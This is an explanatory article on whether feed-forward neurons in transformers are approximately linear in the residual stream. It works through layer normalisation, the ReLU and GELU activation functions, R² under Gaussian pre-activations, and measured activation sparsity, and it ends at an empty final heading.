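# Are feed-forward neurons in transformers approximately linear in the residual stream?

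## What is a feed-forward neuron, and what would make it linear?

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in current large language models. For each token (a word or a piece of one), it keeps a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called the token's residual stream. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with feed-forward layers (also called MLPs or FFNs), which process each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector, so the residual stream at any point is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

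A feed-forward layer consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with one fixed vector of weights, passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a second fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the function's output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out a model's computations from its weights, often treat that output as roughly proportional to the dot product. This approximation is nearly exact for some neurons and layers and badly wrong for others. It can never be exact everywhere, because then the layer's two sets of weights would multiply out into a single matrix and the separate neurons would be redundant.

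*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, and the basic design has changed little since. The original model's residual stream had 512 entries, and each feed-forward layer had 2,048 neurons and used the same weights at every position in the text. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use heavily for this kind of work, has 768 entries and 3,072 neurons per layer.

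### From the residual stream to the neuron's output

In most current models a feed-forward layer starts with layer normalisation, a rescaling step that goes back to *Layer Normalization* (2016). Take a stream $x$ with $d$ entries, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of those entries. Then

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\gamma\odot\hat{x}+\beta,\qquad \hat{x}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. (Many newer models use the variant from *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which skips the subtraction of the mean.) Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, note that the result always lies on an ellipsoid. In plainer terms, $\hat{x}$ has length $\sqrt{d}$ however long $x$ was, so the neurons receive the direction of the stream and nothing about its size.

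One neuron then does the following:

$$s=w\cdot\hat{x},\qquad z=s+b,\qquad a=f(z),\qquad x_{\text{new}}=x+a\,v$$

Here $w$ holds the input weights and $v$ the output weights. The pre-activation $z$ is the dot-product score $s$ plus the neuron's bias $b$, and $a$ is the activation. The layer's output is the sum of $a\,v$ over all its neurons, plus one constant vector. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, defines a neuron as the pair of weight vectors $w$ and $v$.

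The second set of formulas omits the learned vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ because they can be folded into the weights and bias. If the model's raw input weights and bias are $w'$ and $b'$, then $w'\cdot(\gamma\odot\hat{x}+\beta)+b'$ equals $(\gamma\odot w')\cdot\hat{x}+(w'\cdot\beta+b')$, so we can set $w=\gamma\odot w'$ and $b=w'\cdot\beta+b'$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) popularized this convention.

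That leaves the function $f$. The 2017 transformer used ReLU, which returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$$

GPT-2 and many models after it use GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, defined as

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z)$$

with $\Phi(z)$ the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. ReLU multiplies its input by 0 or 1 depending on the sign. GELU multiplies it by a number that slides from 0 to 1. Far from zero the two functions agree (GELU of 3 is 2.996), but close to zero GELU bends: it gives 0.84 at $z=1$ and dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, with −0.16 at $z=-1$. Hendrycks and Gimpel stress that GELU, unlike ReLU, is not a straight line even on the positive side. Many recent models have gated neurons instead, whose activation is the product of two dot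 products, one of them passed through a nonlinear function.

### A neuron worked by hand

Strictly, a function is linear if doubling the input doubles the output and the output for a sum of inputs is the sum of their outputs. A function that is linear apart from an added constant is affine, but interpretability researchers mostly call both "linear". The following example uses that looser meaning. Suppose the residual stream has four entries, $x=(5,1,5,1)$, and the neuron has input weights $w=(1,-0.5,0.5,0)$, bias $b=-0.5$, output weights $v=(0,2,0,-1)$ and a ReLU.

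| Step | Result | Linear in the result of the previous step? |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean, 3 | $(2,-2,2,-2)$ | Yes |
| Divide by the standard deviation, 2 | $\hat{x}=(1,-1,1,-1)$ | No, since the divisor depends on $x$ |
| Dot product with $w$ | $s=1+0.5+0.5+0=2$ | Yes |
| Add the bias | $z=1.5$ | Yes |
| ReLU | $a=1.5$ | No |
| Multiply the output weights by $a$ | $(0,3,0,-1.5)$ | Yes |
| Add to the stream | $x_{\text{new}}=(5,4,5,-0.5)$ | Yes |

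With GELU the activation would be 1.40 and the neuron would add $(0,2.80,0,-1.40)$.

Numerical examples show why both "no" rows fail to be linear. Doubling the stream to $(10,2,10,2)$ also doubles the standard deviation, so the score is still 2 and the neuron adds the same vector as before. For the ReLU, three tokens are enough. The original stream has score 2 and activation 1.5. The stream $(1,5,1,5)$ has score −2, pre-activation −2.5 and activation 0. The stream $(5,5,1,1)$ has score 0, halfway between the other two, so a straight line would put its activation at 0.75, but its pre-activation is −0.5 and its activation is therefore 0.

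How much the normalisation disturbs linearity depends on which inputs are compared. If we add to a single token's stream a vector that is perpendicular to the centred stream and a tenth as long, the standard deviation grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about half a percent, which is negligible. If the added vector is as long as the centred stream, the standard deviation grows by 41%. Researchers usually treat the divisor as a given number for each input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes layer normalisation for a fixed input as an affine map with a scalar rescaling, and then omits it from the notation. That is reasonable for one token at a time, but the divisor varies between tokens, so it is safer to define the dot-product score on the normalised stream than on the raw one.

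The table's last two rows also have an exception in models that normalise a layer's output before adding it to the stream. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models that compute $x+\mathrm{Module}(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$, as above, from models that compute $x+\mathrm{Norm}(\mathrm{Module}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)))$, with a second normalisation on the output. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, two families of openly released models, normalise the output, as does Gemma 3 according to Kan and colleagues. Output normalisation divides the layer's summed output by a number that depends on that output. One neuron's contribution therefore depends on the activations of all the other neurons in the layer for the same token, and the vector that reaches the stream is no longer linear in the activations.

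### Three claims that share a word

Calling feed-forward neurons "approximately linear" may mean that, over ordinary text, a straight line predicts a neuron's activation from its dot-product score. It may instead mean that the neuron or its layer behaves linearly for small changes around a particular input, or that a single matrix plus a constant vector can replace a whole layer. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

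The standard yardstick for the straight line and for the single matrix is R². One takes a sample of tokens, finds the linear map plus constant with the smallest squared error (the linear fit), and computes

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_t\lVert y_t-\hat{y}_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t\lVert y_t-\bar{y}\rVert^2}$$

where $y_t$ is the true output for token $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ the fit's prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average output. A value of 1 means that the function is exactly linear on those inputs, and 0 means that the fit does no better than always guessing the average. For the three tokens above, the best line is $a\approx0.375\,s+0.5$ and R² comes to 0.75. The same neuron with GELU scores 0.68. Now change the bias from −0.5 to 3. All three pre-activations become positive, and R² jumps to exactly 1 for ReLU and above 0.999 for GELU. The weights and the activation function stayed the same throughout, so it makes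 no sense to ask how linear a neuron is without saying which inputs it gets.

Local linearity is a much weaker property. A ReLU neuron is exactly linear in its pre-activation until the pre-activation crosses zero, and any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough region. A local approximation is therefore informative only if we also know how far the input can move before it fails, and whether the slopes at different inputs are related. For example, two ReLU neurons with opposite input weights, no bias and the same output weights together compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-s)=|s|$, where $s$ is the first neuron's pre-activation. This function is linear around every value of $s$ except zero, but if $s$ is distributed symmetrically around zero, the best single line is flat and R² is 0.

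If two ReLU neurons have pre-activations $s$ and $-s$ and opposite output weights, the pair computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-s)=s$. A layer made of such pairs is exactly linear, although each neuron is off half the time and has a kink in the middle of its range. The same is true of GELU, since $\mathrm{GELU}(s)-\mathrm{GELU}(-s)=s\,\Phi(s)+s\,\Phi(-s)=s$. So a layer can be linear even if none of its neurons are. If every neuron is exactly linear on the inputs, the layer must be linear too. But if the neurons are only approximately linear, the layer may be far from linear, because small errors in thousands of neurons can add up while their linear parts cancel. This matters because most published measurements are of layers rather than individual neurons.

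Whipp (2026) reports one such measurement in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, which ran small models over Wikipedia text, recorded each layer's input and output for between 15,000 and 30,000 tokens, and computed the best linear fit's R² on held-out tokens. In these models the recorded input has already been normalised, so the R² leaves out the nonlinearity of normalisation. The fit predicts the layer's own output rather than the updated residual stream, which would resemble the old stream even if the layer added noise. The R² formula sums squared errors over all entries of the output, so entries that vary a lot dominate. In an early GPT-2 layer, Whipp found one output entry with about a hundred times the variance of the median entry. A fit that gets such an entry right can have a high R² and still predict much of the rest of the output poorly.

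Because of this, researchers also put the fitted matrix into the model in place of the layer and check how well the model still predicts text. They measure this by perplexity, which they compute by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then exponentiating. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) reports that making the first feed-forward layer linear raised perplexity by 1.77% in GPT-2 Large and by 513% in Pythia-2.8B, a model from a different family. R² and perplexity can disagree. In Whipp's measurements, the eleventh layer had an R² of 0.86 in Pythia-160m and only 0.67 in GPT-2, but replacing it with a matrix raised perplexity by 12 points in Pythia and 5.5 in GPT-2. The models start from different perplexities,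 so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to read R² as the share of a layer's usefulness that a matrix preserves.

### Does an additive residual stream settle the matter?

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure", because each layer starts with a linear projection of the stream and ends by adding a linear projection back to it. In a note titled *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues that this doesn't mean the computation between the two projections must be fairly linear as well. He asks what the stream is supposed to be linear *with respect to*.

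Hewitt grants that a late residual stream is a sum of all earlier layers' outputs, each with weight 1. But this linearity doesn't help predict what happens when a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the stream at some middle layer. The late stream doesn't shift by $v$, or by any simple function of $v$, because the other terms of the sum change too. Every layer after the change gets a different input and returns a different output, by way of activation functions, normalisation and attention to other tokens. Hewitt adds that a network with no residual connections passes the same test for linearity, since its latest vector is a weighted sum of all its layers' outputs, with weight 1 on the most recent layer and 0 on the others. The test therefore tells us little about transformers, because every network passes it.

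He makes the same argument about feed-forward layers: starting with a matrix multiplication does not make a function any more linear. I think he is right, and that this is enough to show that the architecture alone cannot tell us whether neurons are approximately linear. Elhage and colleagues themselves say that the GELU prevents them from linearising through feed-forward layers.

The architecture alone doesn't determine whether feed-forward neurons are approximately linear in the residual stream, so this has to be measured. In GPT-2 and other models that don't normalise after the output weights, the vector a layer adds to the stream is exactly linear in the layer's activations. Hewitt denies this linearity, but his formula for the layer includes that second normalisation, so his claim applies to models like Gemma 2 and not to transformers in general.

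Hewitt does not object to methods that work. The logit lens applies the model's final output matrix to a middle layer's stream to get a next-token prediction. Steering vectors are fixed vectors added to the stream to change a model's behaviour, and sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that split the stream into many rarely active directions. He accepts that additive changes to the stream can shift high-level concepts to some extent, and suggests that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions that use the additive flow. But he wants such methods to be justified by their results rather than by the architecture.

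Additivity does give one thing that his test passes over. For a given input, it splits a neuron's pre-activation exactly into contributions from everything upstream. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, write it as

$$z=\frac{\sum_k c_k\,(w\cdot u_k)}{\sigma}+b$$

where $c_k$ is the activation of an earlier component, such as a neuron, and $u_k$ is its output vector with the mean removed. The products $w\cdot u_k$ come from the weights alone. For each neuron in four GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B, they kept the most relevant upstream components and set the rest to their average values. With only 5% kept, the altered pre-activation still separated the tokens on which the neuron was active from the others with an AUROC above 0.9 in most layers (0.5 would be chance and 1 perfect). This is evidence about individual neurons, averaged over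 each layer, but it concerns only the linear half of the neuron. They took $\sigma$ from the unaltered run, and the pre-activation comes before the activation function.

The activation function is the main obstacle to working out a neuron's effect by multiplying weights. The input weights times the token embeddings show which tokens raise or lower a neuron's score, and the output weights times the model's final output matrix show which next tokens the neuron makes more likely when it is active. If the activation is close to a straight line in the score, a reader can multiply the two together and trace influence from token to neuron to prediction, or from one neuron to the next, without running the model. Otherwise, the same arithmetic gives wrong answers. For example, the neuron worked by hand above had a score of −2 on its second token. If it were linear, it would subtract a multiple of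 its output weights from the stream there, suppressing whatever they promote, but with a ReLU it adds nothing.

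## How linear can a single ReLU or GELU neuron be?

A neuron's R² depends on its pre-activations, so calculating it requires an assumption about how they are distributed. The most convenient is that the pre-activation $z$ has a normal (Gaussian) distribution across the tokens of a large sample of text, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. (From here on, these letters describe one neuron's pre-activation across many tokens, rather than the entries of one token's stream as in layer normalisation.) Under this assumption, the best line and its R² have exact formulas. For a ReLU neuron, R² depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$ and can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

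Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derived the best linear fit for whole layers with Gaussian inputs. They wanted to learn about the model rather than its data, so they assumed as little as possible about the inputs. Of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy and so assumes the least beyond those two. Hendrycks and Gimpel made a similar assumption when they designed GELU in 2016, arguing that neuron inputs tend to be normally distributed. Whether this is true in trained transformers has to be measured.

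### The slope of the best line

Least squares gives the line $a\approx\alpha+\beta z$ with

$$\beta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f(z),z)}{\sigma^2},\qquad \alpha=\mathbb{E}[f(z)]-\beta\mu$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. For Gaussian $z$, a result called Stein's lemma simplifies the covariance:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f(z),z)=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[f'(z)]$$

The proof takes one integration by parts. The Gaussian density $p$ satisfies $p'(z)=-\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,p(z)$, so

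$$\mathbb{E}[f(z)(z-\mu)]=-\sigma^2\int f(z)\,p'(z)\,dz=\sigma^2\int f'(z)\,p(z)\,dz$$

Dividing by $\sigma^2$ leaves $\beta=\mathbb{E}[f'(z)]$. In words, the slope of the best line is the activation function's own slope, averaged over the tokens.

ReLU has slope 1 above zero and 0 below. It has no derivative at the kink itself, but a Gaussian variable lands exactly on zero with probability zero, so this doesn't matter. The average slope is therefore the probability that $z$ is positive:

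$$\beta=\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$$

The slope of the best-fitting line for a ReLU neuron is the share of tokens on which the neuron is active. For example, a neuron that is active on a tenth of all tokens has a best-fitting line with slope 0.1.

Belrose and Rigg apply the same lemma to the whole input vector. If the normalised stream $\hat{x}$ is Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, its covariance with the neuron's activation is $\Sigma w\,\mathbb{E}[f'(z)]$. (Their paper states the lemma for the average product instead of the covariance, and the two are equal only when the inputs have mean zero.) Linear regression multiplies this covariance by $\Sigma^{-1}$, which gives the coefficients $\mathbb{E}[f'(z)]\,w$. So the best linear prediction from the whole stream uses only the neuron's dot-product score.

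For a layer with input weights $w_i$ and output weights $v_i$, the best-fitting matrix is

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}[f'(z_i)]\;v_i w_i^{\top}$$

Treating every neuron as linear and multiplying the two sets of weights together gives almost the same expression, but without the factor $\mathbb{E}[f'(z_i)]$, so a neuron that is active on 2% of tokens counts as much as one that is active on 98%.

### R² for a ReLU neuron

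The line accounts for a variance of $\beta^2\sigma^2$, so R² is $\beta^2\sigma^2$ divided by the variance of the activation. Write $t=\mu/\sigma$ and let $\varphi$ be the standard normal density. Belrose and Rigg give the average activation of a ReLU neuron as $\mu\Phi(t)+\sigma\varphi(t)$. The same kind of integral gives an average squared activation of $(\mu^2+\sigma^2)\Phi(t)+\mu\sigma\varphi(t)$. Subtracting the square of the first from the second yields the variance, and $\sigma$ cancels:

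$$R^2=\frac{\Phi(t)^2}{(t^2+1)\Phi(t)+t\varphi(t)-\big(t\Phi(t)+\varphi(t)\big)^2}$$

At $t=0$, for example, $\Phi$ is 0.5 and $\varphi$ is 0.399, so the denominator is $0.5-0.159=0.341$ and R² is $0.25/0.341=0.73$. We calculated the following values from this formula.

| $\mu/\sigma$ | Share of tokens active (= slope of the best line) | Variance of the activation, in units of $\sigma^2$ | Variance the line misses, in units of $\sigma^2$ | R² |
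|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.023 | 0.0057 | 0.0052 | 0.09 |
| −1 | 0.159 | 0.068 | 0.043 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.341 | 0.091 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.751 | 0.043 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.960 | 0.0052 | 0.99 |

At $\mu/\sigma=-3$, where the neuron is active on about one token in 740, R² is below 0.01.

*Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning* (Pennington and Worah, 2017) provides an independent check on the middle row. Pennington and Worah studied networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs, shifting each activation function $f$ so that its average was zero. They found that only two properties of $f$ affected the eigenvalues they studied: the average of $f^2$ and the square of the average slope. When the inputs have standard deviation 1, the ratio of the second number to the first is exactly R² for the shifted function, and they prove that the two numbers are equal only if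 $f$ is linear. For ReLU at zero mean, the ratio is 0.733. It rises to 0.884 if the function has slope ¼ below zero, and it is 0 for the absolute value.

Pennington and Worah also measured how well a network could memorise arbitrary targets when they kept its input weights random and trained only its output weights. For a fixed amount of regularisation, the error on the memorised data was lower when the activation function had a lower ratio, meaning it was less linear, and no other detail of the function mattered.

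The fourth column of the table is symmetric around a mean of zero, but R² is not. The best linear fit has exactly the same error for a neuron whose mean pre-activation is two standard deviations above zero as for one whose mean is two below, yet R² is 0.99 for the first and 0.09 for the second. The errors match because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=z+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. Flipping the sign of $z$ turns a mostly active neuron into a mostly inactive one, and the two activations differ only by $z$, which a line fits perfectly. The inactive neuron's R² is low because its activation varies little in the first place.

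So the average R² of a layer's neurons is a poor guide to how nonlinear the layer is. Among neurons with the same $\sigma$ and output weight vectors of the same length, one that is almost always on adds as much nonlinearity to the residual stream as one that is almost always off. A neuron whose mean pre-activation is zero adds about 17 times as much as either, even though its R² is 0.73.

A quadratic term captures much of the variance that the linear fit misses. Shayestehfar (2026), in *Graded Representation Theory of Equivariant Neural Networks*, expands a shifted ReLU in Hermite polynomials, which separate a function of a Gaussian variable into uncorrelated linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts. The quadratic part has variance $\tfrac12\varphi(t)^2\sigma^2$. At $t=0$ this is $0.080\sigma^2$, or 88% of the missed variance, so the best parabola has an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for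 the best line. Parabolas help much less for rarely active neurons. At $t=-2$ the best parabola has an R² of only 0.35, because the function is flat for almost all inputs and then turns sharply upwards, a shape that a parabola also fits poorly.

### Linear while active

The neuron in the table's first row has an R² of 0.09 over all tokens. But on the 2.3% of tokens where it is active, its activation equals its pre-activation, so a line with slope 1 fits perfectly. Whether the neuron counts as nearly linear therefore depends on whether the fit includes the tokens where it is inactive.

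The best line over all tokens fits those active tokens very poorly. In the first row, the line has slope 0.023 and passes through the average activation, $0.0085\sigma$, at $z=\mu$. For a token with a pre-activation of $+\sigma$, three standard deviations above the mean, the line predicts an activation of about $0.077\sigma$. The true activation is $\sigma$, about thirteen times as large.

The right slope depends on the question. It is 1 for tracing what a neuron contributed on a token where it was active. It is $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$ for estimating how the neuron's average activation over a text changes when its pre-activation rises slightly on every token, because the output changes only on tokens where the neuron is active. The second slope is accurate only for small changes. If the neuron's mean pre-activation rises from $-2\sigma$ to 0, its average activation rises by $0.39\sigma$, but the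 slope at $-2\sigma$, 0.023, predicts a rise of $0.046\sigma$. Most of the increase comes from tokens on which the neuron used to be off.

A common way to study a neuron is to collect the tokens on which it is most active. Every ReLU neuron is perfectly linear on such a collection, because selecting tokens with positive $z$ already applies the nonlinear part of the function. These tokens therefore can't be used to test whether a linear description would hold elsewhere.

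GELU is not exactly linear, even when active. Its slope at $z$ is $\Phi(z)+z\varphi(z)$, which is 0.5 at zero and 1.08 at $z=1$, peaks at 1.13 near $z=1.4$, and then falls towards 1. In practice, an active GELU is close to linear. If $z$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best linear fit over the tokens where $z$ is positive has a slope of 1.01 and an R² of 0.99.

### Why the scale matters for GELU

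For a ReLU neuron with $\mu=0$, R² is 0.73 whether $\sigma$ is 0.1 or 10, because multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Shayestehfar proves more generally that, for any function made of two straight pieces that meet at the origin, rescaling a Gaussian input multiplies the linear part and all the higher parts by the same factor. With a bias, R² depends on the ratio of the bias to the scale, which is why the table uses only $\mu/\sigma$.

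GELU has a built-in scale because the normal distribution in its definition has standard deviation 1. It bends mostly between about −2 and 2. Inputs that stay well inside that range cover only a short, nearly straight piece of the curve, but over inputs that spread far beyond it, GELU is close to a ReLU.

The average slope is the same in either case. Belrose and Rigg give a closed form for it, which simplifies to

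$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{GELU}'(z)]=\Phi(m)+\frac{\mu}{(1+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}\,\varphi(m),\qquad m=\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

At $\mu=0$ this is ½ for every $\sigma$. Only the variance around the line changes. Working out the average of $\mathrm{GELU}(z)^2$ with two more uses of Stein's lemma gives, for $\mu=0$,

$$R^2=\frac{1}{1+\frac{2}{\pi}\left[\arcsin q+q\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{1+2\sigma^2}}-1\right)\right]},\qquad q=\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}$$

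Our own values from this formula are below, with ReLU for comparison.

| $\sigma$ (with $\mu=0$) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² for GELU | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| R² for ReLU | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Close to zero, GELU is approximately $\tfrac12 z+0.4z^2$. At $\sigma=0.1$ the first term has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the second of about 0.006, so the second contributes only a little over 1% of the variance. Its share grows with $\sigma$. Beyond $\sigma\approx0.9$ GELU is slightly less linear than ReLU by this measure, and it then approaches ReLU's 0.73 from below. Hendrycks and Gimpel reach the same limit by instead shrinking the normal distribution inside GELU to zero width, which turns GELU into ReLU.

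A GELU neuron can be nonlinear even when $\sigma$ is small. The function has a minimum near $z=-0.75$, where its slope is zero. With $\mu=-0.75$ and $\sigma=0.1$, R² is only about 0.02, because almost all the variation comes from the curvature. But the activation stays near −0.17 with a standard deviation of only 0.003, so for most purposes the neuron adds a constant vector to the stream, which a linear fit can represent.

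### Nonlinear neurons in a linear layer

The pair of opposite neurons described earlier computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$. If $z$ is Gaussian with mean 0, a linear fit in $z$ has an R² of 0.73 for each neuron alone and 1 for the pair's combined output.

The identity becomes less surprising once we split ReLU into two parts:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\tfrac12 z+\tfrac12|z|$$

The first part changes sign with $z$ and the second doesn't. Shayestehfar uses this split to show that in any ReLU layer without biases, however many neurons it has, the part of the output that changes sign with the input is exactly linear. If $F$ is the layer, $W$ the matrix of input weights and $V$ the matrix of output weights, then

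$$F(\hat{x})-F(-\hat{x})=VW\hat{x}$$

All of the layer's nonlinearity is in the other part, $\tfrac12V|W\hat{x}|$, where the absolute value applies to each entry. The pair of opposite neurons is linear because its output weights cancel this part. GELU splits the same way, into $\tfrac12z$ and $z\,(\Phi(z)-\tfrac12)$, and the second term is also unchanged when $z$ changes sign. The equation above therefore also holds for GELU layers without biases.

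However, the cancellation is exact only if the second neuron has the opposite bias as well as the opposite weights. If both biases are 1, the pair computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-s+1)$, which has slope 2 for scores between −1 and 1 and slope 1 outside that range. More generally, each ReLU neuron abruptly changes the slope of the layer's output where its pre-activation is zero, and only a neuron whose pre-activation is zero for exactly the same inputs can cancel that change. There is no obvious reason why training would produce thousands of such matched pairs.

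A layer can still be much more linear than its neurons, depending on whether different neurons' errors add up. Demir and Björnson (2020), in *The Bussgang Decomposition of Non-Linear Systems*, discuss this problem for radio receivers, where engineers have long split the output of an imperfect component into a multiple of the input plus a distortion. The method is named after Julian Bussgang, whose 1952 report considered Gaussian signals passing through a nonlinear device. If two nearly identical signals go through identical components, the distortions are nearly identical too. Engineers often ignore this correlation, and Demir and Björnson warn that the resulting errors can be substantial.

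If two neurons have Gaussian pre-activations with correlation $\rho$, the covariance of their activations' linear parts is proportional to $\rho$, that of their quadratic parts to $\rho^2$, that of their cubic parts to $\rho^3$, and so on. Shayestehfar quotes this rule as Mehler's identity. With $\rho=0.1$, the linear parts have a correlation of 0.1, and the errors of the linear approximation, which are made up of the quadratic and higher parts, have a correlation of at most 0.01.

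In a toy layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons, each pre-activation has $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, every two pre-activations have a correlation of 0.1, and all neurons have identical output weights. The sum of the linear parts has a variance of about 25,200 and the sum of the errors about 890, so the layer's R² is 0.97, although each neuron's R² is only 0.73. Flipping the sign of the output weights for a randomly chosen half of the neurons cancels what the linear parts have in common and lowers the layer's R² to 0.71. Both versions of the layer write along a single direction, but they show that the same neurons can form a layer that is more or less linear than each of them, depending on their output weights.

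Demir and Björnson also point out that the distortion is uncorrelated with the input but not independent of it. For a ReLU with $\mu=0$, the distortion is $\tfrac12|z|$ minus a constant, so $z$ determines it exactly. Radio engineers can treat it as random noise and get a lower bound on how much data a channel carries, but they do better if they use the information it contains. Later layers of a transformer can use that information too, so we can't dismiss the part of a neuron's activation that a line leaves out as noise.

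### When pre-activations are not Gaussian

Stein's lemma in this form holds only for Gaussian variables. For other distributions, the least-squares line still exists, but its slope is not the average slope of the activation function, and the values in the table do not apply.

Suppose a ReLU neuron detects a pattern that occurs on 10% of tokens, and its pre-activation is 4 on those tokens and −1 on the rest. A line can pass through any two points, so the linear fit has an R² of exactly 1. Its slope is 0.8, even though the neuron is active on only a tenth of the tokens. A Gaussian pre-activation with the same mean and standard deviation would give a slope of 0.37 and an R² of 0.62. The neuron works as an on-off switch, which is about as nonlinear as a neuron's role can be, but R² doesn't measure this because the inputs never fall between the two values.

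R² also depends on the tail of the pre-activation distribution. Suppose the pre-activation follows an exponential distribution, which has a long tail towards high values, shifted so that the neuron is active on 2.3% of tokens, as in the table's first row. R² is then 0.26 instead of 0.09, and the slope is 0.11 instead of 0.023. The rare large values account for much of the variance and have a large influence on the fitted line. So measuring how often a neuron is active isn't enough to determine its R².

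Symmetry gives a little protection. If the distribution is symmetric around zero, a ReLU neuron's best line has slope ½ whatever the distribution's shape, and

$$R^2=\frac{1}{2-(\mathbb{E}|z|)^2/\sigma^2}$$

The fraction in the denominator can't exceed 1, so R² lies between 0.5 and 1. A heavy-tailed distribution pushes R² towards 0.5, and two narrow clusters at equal distances from zero push it towards 1.

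The more serious failure is that a neuron's activation can be linear in the residual stream without being linear in the neuron's own pre-activation. With a Gaussian stream, the best linear prediction of the activation uses only that pre-activation. Demir and Björnson point out that this stops being true for non-Gaussian inputs, where the best linear estimate of one component's output may also draw on the inputs of the others. Suppose a ReLU neuron with no bias has pre-activation $s$, and an earlier layer has used two neurons to compute $|s|$ and write it to the stream in a direction of its own. The ReLU neuron's activation is $\tfrac12s+\tfrac12|s|$, which is an exactly linear function of the stream because the stream contains both terms. As a function of $s$ alone, the activation still has a kink, and if $s$ is Gaussian, the best linear fit still has an R² of 0.73. For the two kinds of linearity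 to coincide, the whole stream has to be jointly Gaussian, not just each pre-activation by itself.

Belrose and Rigg partly address this by extending their formulas to mixtures of Gaussians, such as one for each kind of input, adding the covariance within each group to the covariance between the groups' averages. Where even a mixture is too restrictive, they suggest starting from the Gaussian solution and refining it by gradient descent on real samples. One can also get a linear fit without the formulas by running an ordinary regression on recorded activations. But the regression matrix may use directions that the neurons' input weights don't contain, so a good fit doesn't guarantee that multiplying input weights by output weights would have worked.

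## What inputs do neurons in trained models receive?

The formulas for a single neuron depend on the mean and width of its pre-activations, which researchers rarely publish. They much more often publish the share of a layer's activations that are exactly zero, because a computer can skip the arithmetic for those neurons. For ReLU neurons, this is also the share of pre-activations on the flat side of the kink, and it is above 80% in most of the trained ReLU models measured so far.

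### How often neurons are active

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li and colleagues, 2022) found that ReLU activations in trained transformers are mostly zero, although nothing in the training objective rewards zeros. *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) measured this in OPT, a family of ReLU models from Meta. More than 90% of activations were zero in every layer. The average was 96% in the models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and 97% in the model with 6.7 billion, where an average neuron is therefore active on about 3% of tokens.

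Most current models use smooth activation functions that almost never return exactly zero, but some developers have gone back to ReLU and square its output. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured two such models in *BitSparse*. In Nemotron-H-8B, which combines attention, feed-forward and Mamba layers, 92.7% of feed-forward activations were zero, and the share hardly varied between batches of text. The other was a 162-million-parameter model that they trained themselves and checked every 300 steps. About half of its activations were zero at the start, and the share quickly rose to 82%.

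With random weights, one would expect half of the pre-activations to be negative. *Spike No More* (2023), a study of training stability, assumes that a layer's weights and inputs are normally distributed and concludes that half are negative. It supports the assumption by showing that the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers look close to normal before and after training. But in Zhu and colleagues' small model, training clearly pushes most of the pre-activations below zero.

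In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with gated ReLU neurons and found that an average token activated 911 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer, or 16%. When they added a small penalty on the size of the activations, the average fell below 30 neurons, about half a percent, with almost no loss in performance. In the penalised model, the first two layers were the least active and activity peaked in the first half of the network. The number of active neurons also varied widely between tokens. Fragments of web addresses activated few neurons, while words like "formaldehyde" activated many, and the token that activated the most neurons in a layer often activated more than ten times the layer's average.

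### What low activity does to R²

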